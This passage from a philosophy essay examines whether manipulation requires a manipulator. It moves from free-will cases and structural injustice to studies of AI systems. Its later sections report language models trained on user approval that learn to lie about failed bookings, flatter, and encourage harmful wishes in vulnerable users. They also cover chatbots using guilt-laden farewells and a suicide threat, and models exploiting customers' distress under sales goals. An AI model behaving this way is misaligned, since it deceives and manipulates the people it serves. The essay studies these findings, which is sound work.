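Klenk connects this to technology through *affordances*, which are the actions and states of mind that an object makes more or less likely for particular people. A chair makes sitting easy, and a gun makes it more likely that someone will die in a heated argument. Klenk thinks an affordance can violate people's entitlements even though the object has no aims. If people are entitled to the truth, a recommender system that makes false beliefs more likely contributes to a violation, and someone it leads to believe that the 2020 US election was rigged has therefore been manipulated.

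Klenk's other main example is less convincing. Langdon Winner described underpasses so low that they kept certain classes of people from reaching desirable places for recreation. According to Klenk, if all citizens are entitled to use a public beach, the underpasses manipulate those who can't get there. But in Winner's account someone built the underpasses low on purpose, so this isn't an injustice without an agent. The underpasses also don't have to change what anyone believes or wants. A family that wants to go to the beach but can't reach it has been excluded, which is different from being manipulated.

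### Whether the account covers too much

Klenk's definition may cover many harms other than manipulation. Suppose a county illegally underfunds the schools in its poorest district. One pupil, Maria, leaves without understanding percentages and later believes that a loan at 3% a month costs 3% a year. She was entitled to better teaching, and the lack of it explains her mistake. Most people would say that the county had failed her, and would use the word "manipulated" only for what a lender might do with her mistake. The definition also doesn't separate manipulation from coercion, though Klenk treats them as different. A robber's threat violates his victim's rights and explains why the victim hands over his wallet.

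Klenk could accept that Maria was manipulated. Enoch responds similarly to the worry that, on a demanding theory of justice, few of our preferences would be fully autonomous. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees, and that if injustice has compromised many of our preferences, the problem is with our politics, not his theory. This reply works better for autonomy, which people can lose in many ways, than for manipulation, because the word "manipulation" is useful partly for distinguishing one way of wronging people from others, such as neglect and force.

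Klenk would do better with a narrower definition that required the injustice to consist in misdirecting the person's reasoning, rather than in threatening her or leaving her without something she needed. This definition would still include Othello and the user who feels guilty about leaving, but it would exclude Maria, the robber's victim and the family who can't reach the beach. It would probably also exclude hermeneutical injustice, since a missing concept is something that people needed and didn't get, and Klenk would then lose his best example of an injustice that no particular person commits.

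Either version makes manipulation a moralised concept, of the kind that Allen Wood warns against. An investigator couldn't report that the farewells manipulate users until she had decided what the company owed them. Enoch replies to a similar concern that we rarely need a complete theory of justice, because we can often rely on obvious injustices. This works for the hungry woman, but people haven't agreed on what a chatbot's users are entitled to. It would be circular for the investigator to say that they were entitled not to be manipulated, so she would have to name some other right, such as a right not to be misled about whether anyone will be lonely.

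Pettigrew thinks a circle of this kind also threatens Enoch's account. He imagines a society that raises women to be fairly altruistic and men to be fairly self-centred, then gives both the roles they have learned to want. Whether the society is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are faulty, but on Enoch's account, whether they are faulty depends on whether the society is oppressive.

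### Whether an injustice needs someone who commits it

If injustices always need someone to commit them, Klenk's account brings back the agent he wanted to do without. He uses the example of hermeneutical injustice to try to avoid this. People may have helped create the gap in a society's concepts long ago, but he says we probably don't need to mention them to explain its effects today.

That may be true of the effects but not of the injustice. A doctor can explain why an old scar restricts a patient's arm without mentioning the person who stabbed him, but the wound came from an assault only because someone inflicted it. Similarly, what people did in the past may be what makes a gap in the language an injustice.

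Klenk has a better reply if he locates the injustice in what people fail to receive. A society might owe its members a fair chance to understand their lives, and could fail to provide it even if everyone behaved reasonably. Iris Marion Young develops this idea in her work on structural injustice. It would also explain why a faulty speech program might wrong Othello when a bad dream doesn't. Nobody owes him protection from dreams, but the company that supplies the program might owe him a product that doesn't generate accusations against his wife. On this reply, manipulation doesn't require a wrongdoer, but it does require someone who owes the target something. The reply works only if someone's rights can be infringed when nobody has acted wrongly, which many philosophers dispute.

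### When a blind cause replaces the manipulator

Philosophers who study free will have invented many cases in which a natural force affects someone as a manipulator would, to ask whether that person is responsible for what she does next. In the first of four cases by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum's reasoning more selfish, and he decides to kill a man called White. In the second, they programme his character in advance. In the third, a selfish society shapes his character. The fourth contains only ordinary causes, in a deterministic world where the past and the laws of nature allow just one future. Pereboom argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility. So if Plum isn't responsible in the first, he isn't responsible in the last, and neither is anyone else whose actions have such causes.

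Alfred Mele's zygote argument has a similar structure. Diana, a goddess who knows the laws of nature and the state of her deterministic universe, creates a zygote in such a way that the resulting person, Ernie, will perform a particular action thirty years later. Many people think Ernie isn't responsible for this action. But he doesn't seem to differ in any relevant way from other people in a deterministic world, so they don't seem to be responsible for their actions either.

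*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) divides most replies into two groups, hard-line and soft-line. Hard-liners accept that the manipulated person is responsible, or at least deny that we can rule it out. Michael McKenna, for example, starts with the ordinary Plum of Pereboom's fourth case. He says that an open-minded person should be undecided about whether this Plum is responsible, and therefore also about the Plum whose brain the scientists control. Soft-liners look for a difference between manipulated people and everyone else. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom mentions a prominent soft-line reply that makes the absence of intentional manipulation a condition of responsibility. Other soft-liners point to the way the manipulation bypassed the person's capacity to assess and revise her own values.

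Cases without a blameworthy manipulator help to test these replies. Mele mentions a version of the zygote case in which Diana is "stark raving mad" and so not responsible herself. He also describes Sally, a gentle woman who murders her neighbour after psychologists implant a killer's values in her overnight. In a variation, a strange electromagnetic storm has the same effect on a woman called Natalie. If Natalie isn't responsible for the murder she commits, Sally's lack of responsibility probably doesn't depend on the psychologists' intentions.

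Some philosophers still think that the manipulator matters. Xiaofei Liu describes a version of Plum whose character results from random radio signals, sent by a machine that nobody designed or controls. Liu argues that this Plum is no different from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, so we should hold him responsible. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that the signals do differ from the ordinary causes that act on most people if they suddenly replace values that would have prevented Plum from even wanting to kill. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation changes the kind of causal process that produces the behaviour, so that the person no longer exercises intentional agency at all. This gives a reason to treat manipulation differently from ordinary causes,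 but it doesn't explain why many people would excuse Natalie.

On balance, the cases suggest that a target's responsibility depends more on what happened to her capacities than on whether someone planned it, and that a manipulator's presence needn't remove responsibility. Mele's Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months, but he sometimes gives in to urges that he could resist. He seems equally responsible whether the urges arise normally or because a manipulator flashes subliminal messages at him. The user who stays up talking to the chatbot is more like Carl than Sally, since she could have closed the app. She may be partly responsible for her late night even if the message manipulated her.

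Natalie's case partly supports Klenk, because it shows that we can describe what has happened to a person, and assess its importance, without first finding an agent who did it. But it doesn't support his claim about injustice. The storm violates nobody's rights, so on his account Sally's behaviour is manipulated and Natalie's isn't, although the same judgement about responsibility seems right for both. Both women underwent a change that bypassed their capacities, which fits an influence account better. Klenk can fairly answer that he is defining manipulation, not responsibility, and Enoch likewise separates autonomy from responsibility. But then judgements about responsibility in these cases can't be evidence for Klenk's definition.

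David Alm's proposal is closer to Klenk's view, since it also gives weight to the target's complaint. According to De Marco and Cyr, Alm argues that manipulated people, unlike people with ordinary causal histories, have a reason to resent what happened to them, and that this is enough to remove their responsibility. But resentment is normally directed at someone, and Natalie has no one to resent for the storm.

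## The view that a social structure can manipulate

An institution, unlike a storm that changes someone's values, consists of people, even if none of them planned its effects. Allen Wood accepts that there can be manipulation without a manipulator, and his examples are advertising as an institution and the market system. Someone who grows up among advertisements may come to feel that every worry calls for a purchase, although no single advertiser meant to teach her that.

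Marcia Baron replies that advertisers, not advertising, do the manipulating. She makes a similar point about coercion, which Wood thinks needs no coercer. According to Harrison's (2015) review of the essay collection *Manipulation*, she thinks coercion without a coercer is more naturally called force. Harrison adds that someone forced across the road by another person's threats may lose some dignity, unlike someone forced across by a barking dog.

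Baron's reply works well for advertisers who know what they are doing, but less well when a practice survives because of its effects and the people who follow it never think about those effects. Suppose the shops in a region once kept sweets wherever there was room. The shops that kept them by the till sold more, because tired parents gave in to their children there, and these shops were more likely to survive a bad year. New owners copied the survivors. A generation later, almost every shop has sweets by the till, and the owners think of it simply as where sweets go. The layout meets the selection condition, and parents who give in act against their own better judgement. But the owners aren't trying to get round anyone's judgement, and they need not be reckless.

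The example supports a narrower claim than Wood's. It shows how a market could preserve a manipulative practice, but it does not show that the market system is itself manipulative. Markets often influence people by giving them reasons. When the price of coffee rises, a person who switches to tea is responding sensibly to the change in price.

### Injustice without a culprit

In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, Iris Marion Young (2003) describes a harm that arises from many people's ordinary conduct. Sandy, a single mother of two, has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She works as a sales clerk in a suburban shopping centre and spends more than three hours a day on buses. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but the flats near her work are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a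 down payment for a car so she can live further out. After two months she finds a one-bedroom flat, then learns that the landlord, like most landlords, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She can't pay it and may become homeless.

Young thinks that Sandy suffers an injustice, not just bad luck. Unlike a lightning strike, a shortage of decent, affordable housing is a predictable result of how people build, buy, lend and plan. The Blog of the APA's *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (2025) adds that Sandy lives in an affluent society where other people benefit from the practices that put her in this position.

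Young uses "social structure" to mean the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings that shape what people in different positions can do. People reproduce a structure by acting within it. If families move to the suburbs because they believe suburbs are more comfortable than city districts, the suburbs gain better schools and shops. The districts they leave lose resources and become less comfortable, so the belief comes true. Sandy looks for a home in the suburbs partly for the same reasons as everyone else, and her search adds a little to the demand that prices her out.

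It would be hard to blame anyone for Sandy's situation as a whole. Young describes a *liability model* of responsibility, in which people look for a particular party whose past conduct caused a harm, usually to punish that party or obtain compensation. They treat the harm as a departure from an acceptable background, and finding one party guilty usually clears the others. Young includes strict liability, which doesn't require fault, because it also involves tracing a harm to a particular party. In Sandy's case the background is the problem, and nobody can trace her eviction to any one professional's wish to live downtown.

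Young therefore adds *political responsibility*, which people have because they take part in a structure that produces injustice. It requires them to work with others to change the structure, but leaves them considerable freedom to decide how. What each person should do depends on her connection to the injustice and on her power, privilege and interest in changing things. Sandy has some of this responsibility too, since people in her position often understand best what a new policy would do. Young would still blame and punish those who deserve it, such as banks that refuse to lend in certain neighbourhoods and landlords who let their buildings decay.

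*Why the Social Connection Model Fails* objects that taking part in an unjust structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a responsibility to change it. Participants seem responsible because most of them also meet some other condition, such as benefiting from the injustice or being able to reduce it. This seems right for companion apps. A regulator who has never opened one may have more responsibility for reducing guilt-inducing farewells than a lonely user who talks to a chatbot every night.

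Young's example also shows why structural injustice isn't enough for manipulation. Sandy reasons well throughout, but all her options are bad. If the market wrongs her, it does so by limiting her options, without distorting how she chooses among them. A structural account of manipulation has to explain how a structure could distort the way people choose.

### Small effects on millions of people

Benn and Lazar (2021) offer such an account for AI in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*. "Automated Influence" is their term for using AI to collect and analyse data about people and then target them with interventions intended to shape their behaviour. Targeted advertising and social media feeds are typical examples.

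Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways to criticise a practice of this kind. An *interactional* criticism concerns what one party does to another who has a claim against it. Such a claim holds whether or not other people support it. Abolitionists needed allies to end slavery, but enslaved people's claims didn't depend on that support. A *structural* criticism concerns how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources, or what its small effects on individuals add up to. They think no individual has a claim to a particular distribution of these things, so a society has to decide together which one it wants.

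They consider the interactional case against targeted advertising fairly weak. Choosing an advertisement to exploit a person's weaknesses may be manipulative, but most targeting only matches products to likely buyers, and targeting isn't much more effective on any given person than other advertising. They are more worried about what they call *stochastic manipulation*, in which each intervention is unlikely to change what a particular person does, but the interventions together change what a group does.

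For example, a campaign might send a misleading, frightening message to five million voters that raises each voter's chance of supporting its candidate from 50% to 50.2%. The expected gain is 5,000,000 × 0.002, or 10,000 votes. If those people would otherwise have voted for her only opponent, her margin improves by 20,000. If voters decide independently, the standard deviation of her total is at most about 1,100 votes, roughly a ninth of the expected gain. The campaign can therefore be almost certain that it will gain votes while having almost no idea whose votes it will change. If the message drives no one away from the candidate, it changes about one vote in 500.

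These figures don't show that the influence is manipulative. An accurate reminder of when the polls close could produce the same 10,000 votes, and few people would object to sending it to everyone. Benn and Lazar therefore offer a separate sufficient condition. An influence is manipulative if it changes someone's behaviour by undermining her ability to choose among her options in ways that advance her goals, for example by preying on her emotions or biases. The influence need not be hidden. Unlike the reminder, the frightening message meets this condition when it works.

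### What each voter can complain about

Benn and Lazar think that stochastic manipulation doesn't gravely wrong the individuals it affects. In their view, manipulation is wrong partly because it undermines the target's autonomy and partly because the manipulator treats the target as an inferior. The odds of success don't affect the loss of autonomy, but they do affect this disrespect, because someone who succeeds against the odds shows less of it than someone who was almost certain to succeed.

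Benn and Lazar support this with an argument that can be illustrated with an example. A strategist sends Ben a message that is almost certain to change his vote, and it does. She sends another message to 500 strangers, with a 1 in 500 chance of changing each person's vote. It changes Carla's vote but not Dev's. If the strategist wrongs Carla as seriously as she wrongs Ben, then she also wrongs Dev almost as seriously as she wrongs Ben, because a failed attempt to manipulate someone isn't much less wrong than a successful attempt with the same odds. But the message had no effect on Dev, and his complaint is clearly much weaker than Ben's. Benn and Lazar conclude that the strategist wrongs Carla less than she wrongs Ben.

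The comparison between Carla and Dev is open to doubt. If a gunman fires at two people and hits only one, who loses a leg, both have a serious complaint, but the injured person's is much larger. By Benn and Lazar's account, Carla has lost some autonomy and Dev has lost none. If manipulation is wrong mainly because of that loss, Carla's complaint could be nearly as strong as Ben's and far stronger than Dev's. The argument works only if disrespect matters more than the loss.

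Benn and Lazar's reason for discounting Carla's complaint also depends on an agent's attitude. If the company's farewell program had chosen the message, no strategist would have shown her any disrespect, so there would be no disrespect for the long odds to reduce. She would still have lost some autonomy, which the odds don't affect. Their reason therefore doesn't apply when there is no manipulator, although part of the complaint disappears as well. What remains may still be small because so little depends on one person's vote, which is another reason they give for thinking that the stakes for individuals are low.

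### Power over a population

Benn and Lazar's deeper objection to stochastic manipulation is that it gives a few people power over very many. A company that could move 10,000 votes would have political power that nobody had granted it, even if it never used it. Technology companies also know how well their methods work, while everyone else has to guess. Benn and Lazar compare citizens to people who suspect that some of their neighbours are Cylons, robots from a television series that look human and obey a central controller. Even if there are very few Cylons, the suspicion makes honest debate difficult. People tend to think that online influence works on others but not on themselves, so it can damage trust even if it changes no votes.

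More recent work gives reasons to worry about both the power and the individuals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that five to ten months after a conversation, AI systems' effects on people's attitudes had shrunk substantially but were still detectable, while human persuaders' effects were not. It also warns that the companies that supply persuasive AI could gain influence, even if all users had equal access to it. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides in each conversation, so this is evidence about persuasion in general, much of which may not be manipulative.

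*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) considers AI assistants that act for users but belong to platform companies. It accepts that stochastic manipulation usually does individuals little harm, citing how rarely people click on targeted advertisements. But an assistant that had learned about someone through years of conversation could influence her far more reliably, and she would find it harder to leave than a website. If so, each person would face more than a small chance of being manipulated, and by Benn and Lazar's reasoning would have a more serious complaint.

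However, one can object to a platform's power without calling it manipulation. A platform that sent accurate voting reminders only to supporters of the party it preferred could swing an election without distorting anyone's reasoning. Political philosophers would call the platform's position *domination*, which means having unaccountable power to interfere in other people's lives, even if one never uses it. A critic could therefore say that what is called structural manipulation is only domination or bad design. She might also suspect that talking about structures lets companies avoid blame.

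Whether these objections succeed depends on what "structural manipulation" means. It might mean that the structure itself manipulates people, that people manipulate one another through it, or that a group is manipulated without any of its members being manipulated.

### The structure as manipulator

Young warns against treating social structures as things separate from people, because they "exist only in the action and interaction of persons". This is a reason to be careful about saying that a structure itself manipulates. Saying that the housing market did something to Sandy summarises what thousands of people did. But a practice such as keeping sweets by the till is much more specific than a whole market, and it persists because of its effect on tired parents. The claim that a structure manipulates is most plausible for practices and algorithms that persist because of their effects on people,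 and least plausible for "the market" or "society".

"Domination" is the wrong word for such practices. A shopkeeper who puts sweets by the till has hardly any power over parents, who can shop elsewhere, although other shops probably do the same. "Bad design" also fits poorly, because nobody designed the layout for its effect, though it fits some online cases better. In *Designing AI for Humans*, Basol uses "structural manipulation" for the way AI systems shape decisions through design choices, such as how they rank content or whether they optimise for engagement. Designers make these choices, but a critic who calls a design bad still has to say what is bad about it. One possible answer is that it gets people to act against their own judgement.

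The worry that this view shelters companies from blame is more serious. A company might say that competition forces it to use guilt-inducing farewells, because it would lose users to other apps if it dropped them. The philosophers writing for Cardiff University name an algorithm as the manipulator, but this need not excuse its maker, just as calling a dog dangerous doesn't excuse an owner who lets it off the lead. This reply works less well for a practice that a whole industry has drifted into, because no single company controls the practice.

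Maeve McKeown divides structural injustices into *pure* ones, which no one is in a position to correct, *avoidable* ones, which powerful agents could correct but don't, and *deliberate* ones, which powerful agents keep going because they benefit. Companies that used guilt-inducing farewells without knowing it might at first be part of something close to a pure case. Once they learned how the farewells worked and could agree to drop them, the case would be avoidable. If a company lobbied against such an agreement to protect its income, the case would become deliberate. A company that merely keeps quiet and goes on profiting is harder to classify. Vittorio Bufacchi objects that McKeown doesn't sufficiently analyze intention, on which the deliberate category depends.

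### The structure as channel

The claim that people manipulate one another through a structure is much easier to accept. Benn and Lazar think the most serious online manipulation is of this traditional kind. Recommendation algorithms promote whatever holds attention, and manipulators' content is very good at holding the attention of the people they manipulate. A man who looks up exercises for back pain may, a few videos later, be listening to someone who frightens patients into buying a useless supplement. The seller is the manipulator, and the platform's role is to connect him with his audience.

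An aim theorist can agree with all of this, so it doesn't support the claim that manipulation can occur without a manipulator. The charge of bad design is also correct, since it describes what the platform has done wrong, and it is compatible with charging the seller with manipulation. A platform might try to shelter itself by saying that the seller did the manipulating, but the structural criticism prevents this from being a complete answer.

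*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests connecting the system more closely to somebody's aims by attributing an intention to it based on what its designers or users intend, what the product is for, or what effects are foreseeable. If the intention comes from designers or users, the system is a channel for it. If it comes only from foreseeable effects, the word "intention" adds very little, because someone can foresee an effect without wanting it. Foreseeability also wouldn't cover the careful engineers, who could not have known that their program would select appeals to guilt.

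### Manipulation of a group

In the election example, stochastic manipulation happened to individuals, although the evidence for it exists only at the level of the group. The message frightened particular people into changing their votes, but nobody can tell which people they were. Group statistics can make it harder for a firm to escape criticism, because researchers may be able to show that a campaign changed 10,000 votes even when no single voter could show that it had changed hers.

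Benn and Lazar's example of Amazon's Prime badge comes closer. The badge may help each customer find a product that suits her, but when millions of customers follow it, Amazon's competitors lose business and power in retail becomes more concentrated. Benn and Lazar say that stochastic manipulation exploits people's failure to coordinate, as in a tragedy of the commons, where each farmer sensibly grazes one more cow and together they ruin the pasture. But if the badge leads customers to what they want and contains nothing false, Benn and Lazar's complaint is about Amazon's power over the market, and the critic is right that "domination" is the better word here.

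A committee provides a clearer example of a group that someone can manipulate without misleading any of its members. Ann, Bo and Cy must choose a library, a pool or a park, and they vote on two options at a time:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Library | Pool | Park |
| Bo | Pool | Park | Library |
| Cy | Park | Library | Pool |

The chair wants the park, so she puts the library against the pool first. The library wins with Ann's and Cy's votes, then loses to the park, which Bo and Cy prefer. If she had started with the pool against the park, the pool would have won and then lost to the library. Everyone votes sincerely and knows all the facts, but the chair has decided the outcome by choosing the order.

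If a clerk had drawn the same voting order out of a hat, the park would still have won, and the result would have been arbitrary but hardly manipulated. For a case between these two, suppose towns with parks attract more residents, and new towns copy the voting rules of towns that grow. A voting order that favours parks could then spread because it produces parks, without anyone planning this. A defender of the selection condition could call those committees manipulated, but only if she thinks a committee has reasoning of its own that a voting rule can distort.

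## Evidence that AI systems acquire manipulative behaviour nobody planned

The five views disagree about cases in which manipulative influence arises without a plan, so their disagreement matters in practice only if those cases occur. As recently as 2023, Carroll, Chan and colleagues could say only that nobody could rule such cases out (*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*). They divided the question into four parts (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and asked what it would take to measure each.

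A system has an *incentive* to influence people in some way if doing so raises its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by diagramming how the system's outputs affect its reward and checking whether any path runs through people's beliefs or feelings. In the imagined farewell program, one path runs from the wording to the user's guilt to how long she stays. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because training may end before the system finds it. A language model can also learn to manipulate without an incentive, by picking up manipulative phrases from the novels and web pages it is trained to imitate.

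Carroll and colleagues say that a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. There is no agreed test for this. One proposal is to change what the system's actions achieve and see whether its behaviour adapts. The farewell program plans nothing, but it would pass because it would switch to other messages if guilt stopped working. The test therefore seems to detect something closer to the selection condition than to what an aim theorist means by intent.

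*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system influences them. Asking them is unreliable because the question suggests that something happened. To measure *harm*, researchers have to compare a person with how she would have been without the influence, and people disagree about the right comparison. For example, someone who stops using a news feed might read better newspapers or none at all.

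### Training a model on users' approval

Incentives are the easiest of the four to study, because researchers can create them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from users. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the test conversations. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers adjusted the model to make well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, then sent it back for more conversations. They used four settings:

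| Setting | What simulated users tended to reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To say that it had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | Advice that led to an enjoyable experience | To leave out the risks |
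| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Nobody wrote manipulative replies for the model to copy. As with the farewell program, these replies began as random variations and spread because they worked. They appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

The researchers repeated the therapy-style chats with mostly sensible users, because it was unrealistic to assume that everyone would reward harmful encouragement. Only 2% had backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly.

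Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total in some runs. This reduced the harmful behaviour very little, though it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxicity. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and more often tried to talk users out of booking at all, which is harder to detect.

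When Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes it also wrote that it should manipulate the user for the user's benefit. The researchers are cautious about treating this as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its replies.

The experiment shows that unplanned manipulation can happen, but it doesn't measure how often. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble. They foresaw the general kind of behaviour and built rewards that favoured it, though they didn't aim at any particular tactic. Some of their efforts to remove the behaviour failed, and later work hasn't produced a dependable remedy. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which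 used similar settings, found that safety training can reduce or worsen the harmful behaviour, depending on the setting's design.

Companies do train on real users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes using people's "Love" reactions to Meta's chatbot as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. The reward based on reactions sometimes penalised the chatbot for properly refusing a request, because users rarely react to refusals with "Love". *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that another chatbot's developers decided against training directly on thumbs-up signals. They had found that users tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model could learn to flatter. They still use the signals to help rank possible replies.

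### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

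OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for flattery. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. This trial was a poor safeguard because people who enjoy flattery will approve of a flattering model in a trial, just as they do in training. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

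The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days of this behaviour could have affected a great many people.

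Some of this behaviour fits an influence account well, because someone who is told that a rash plan is brilliant may act on a false belief about it. It is less clear whether the selection condition applies, since OpenAI could only say that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

Probably nobody at OpenAI intended the flattery, which the company's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged. Much of the account comes only from OpenAI, but it includes several facts that reflect poorly on the company. For example, its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so they could have foreseen the problem. OpenAI went ahead with the release despite testers' doubts, but the behaviour did not last long once the company recognised it.

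### Farewells in companion apps

The origin of the manipulative farewells in real companion apps is less clear. De Freitas and colleagues had two people read all 1,200 replies and sort the manipulative ones by tactic. Counting Flourish, a wellness app that produced none, 31% of the replies were manipulative. About a third of the manipulative replies told users they were leaving too soon, and another 13% used the language of physical restraint, as when a chatbot described grabbing the user's arm.

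In the experiment with 1,161 participants, the plea "Please don't leave, I need you!" was among the less effective messages. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it stayed for 98 seconds on average, about six times as long as after a neutral goodbye, and sent 3.6 further messages instead of 0.23. De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations in which participants replied to a manipulative farewell. In three quarters of them, the participant still wanted to go and said so again. Many were being polite, but a program that measures success in minutes would count their replies as successes.

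In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and said how they would react. The needy and coercive messages made them more inclined to stop using the app, to warn others about it and to hold the company liable. The promise of "one more thing" had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only cancellations and complaints would therefore have little reason to remove its most effective message.

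It is unclear whether anyone intended these messages. The companies make money from longer use, and De Freitas and colleagues think Flourish's clean record supports the idea that a designer's goals affect how an app behaves. But one app is weak evidence, since Flourish may also differ in its underlying model or instructions. Users may also have prompted some of the pleas. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and some people may have asked for a clingy one.

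Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, are more confident. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One companion threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The researchers infer that companies design these systems to keep users, based on the chatbots' behaviour and the companies' need for profit. But we would see the same evidence if an unsupervised selecting program at a profit-making company had produced the behaviour.

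It is clearer that the companies could have found the messages. Even at Chai's rate of 13.5%, the lowest of the five, someone who said goodbye 20 times would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one manipulative reply, if the replies are independent. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that human-like cues have become so normal in chatbots that designers may not see an ethical problem with them. That might explain why a designer who read the messages left them in place, but it is a weak excuse for keeping a message like "No, you're not going."

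*Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of companion apps, reports 100 instances of design that steered users' choices against their interests. Annotators disagreed about only eight, mostly about how far an app can go to hold users' attention or make money before it becomes manipulative.

There is less evidence about what happened after the companies had notice. De Freitas and colleagues audited each app once, so they couldn't tell whether anyone later changed the messages. Chen and Hiniker's interviews don't settle this either, because some participants were describing relationships that had already ended.

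### How much current models manipulate

Researchers who measure manipulation in current models usually give the model a goal, so their studies are more informative about unplanned methods than about unplanned aims. Some studies score the process of influence, some score its outcome, and some score both.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) scored both. In this Google DeepMind study, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered questions about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read one-sided information cards, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one answer. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

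The researchers scored tactics only in the policy conversations. When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. When it was given only the goal, 8.8% did. In those replies the model used tactics nobody had asked for, though it used them to serve a goal someone had chosen.

More manipulation didn't reliably produce more influence. In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of belief. However, the outcome scores don't directly measure successful manipulation, because they include any movement towards the model's goal, even when good arguments produced it.

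Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, scored only the process, but they tested 15 models and collected 619,600 replies. They imagined businesses that use AI assistants to advise customers. In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund every time. After a one-sentence instruction to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's shortage of money as the reason.

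To see whether assistants were exploiting a customer's situation, the researchers compared such customers with otherwise similar ones who said that they were calm or that money was no problem. Across nine models whose weights anyone can download, the results were:

| Instruction to the assistant | Replies pushing the business's option | Extra exploitation of distress | Extra exploitation of money worries |
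|---|---|---|---|
| No sales goal | 13.9% | – | – |
| Sales goal | 54.1% | 6.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Sales goal, with points for success | 69.3% | 11.6 points | 15.8 points |
| Sales goal, to be kept hidden | 26.2% | No clear effect | 10.2 points |

The plain sales instruction didn't mention distress or money, so the business in that case aimed at a sale and the exploitation came from the model. Marcia Baron's account fits this well, since it requires only an aim and recklessness about the means. The behaviour is also avoidable, since GPT-6.1-sol, one of OpenAI's newer models, pushed the business's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. However, the newest Gemini model in the study exploited both distress and money worries more than the downloadable models did on average.

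Jiang and colleagues also trained software to examine conversations from the outside, as a regulator might. It was good at detecting whether a sales pitch exploited the customer's situation, even when the assistant had orders to hide its goal. But when the goal was hidden, the software did little better than chance at detecting whether the business had set one, until the researchers trained it on examples of assistants hiding a goal. So an outsider may be able to apply an influence account to a conversation without being able to tell whether an aim account is satisfied.

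Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, ran an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives as they talked. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than those of people without the interface. This supports the idea behind the disclosure test, that manipulation loses much of its force when people learn how it works. It may not always do so, since *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people recognised manipulative designs and said the designs had influenced them anyway. Smith, Eslami and colleagues built their chatbot to manipulate, so their experiment is evidence about the effects of manipulation and not about how it arises.

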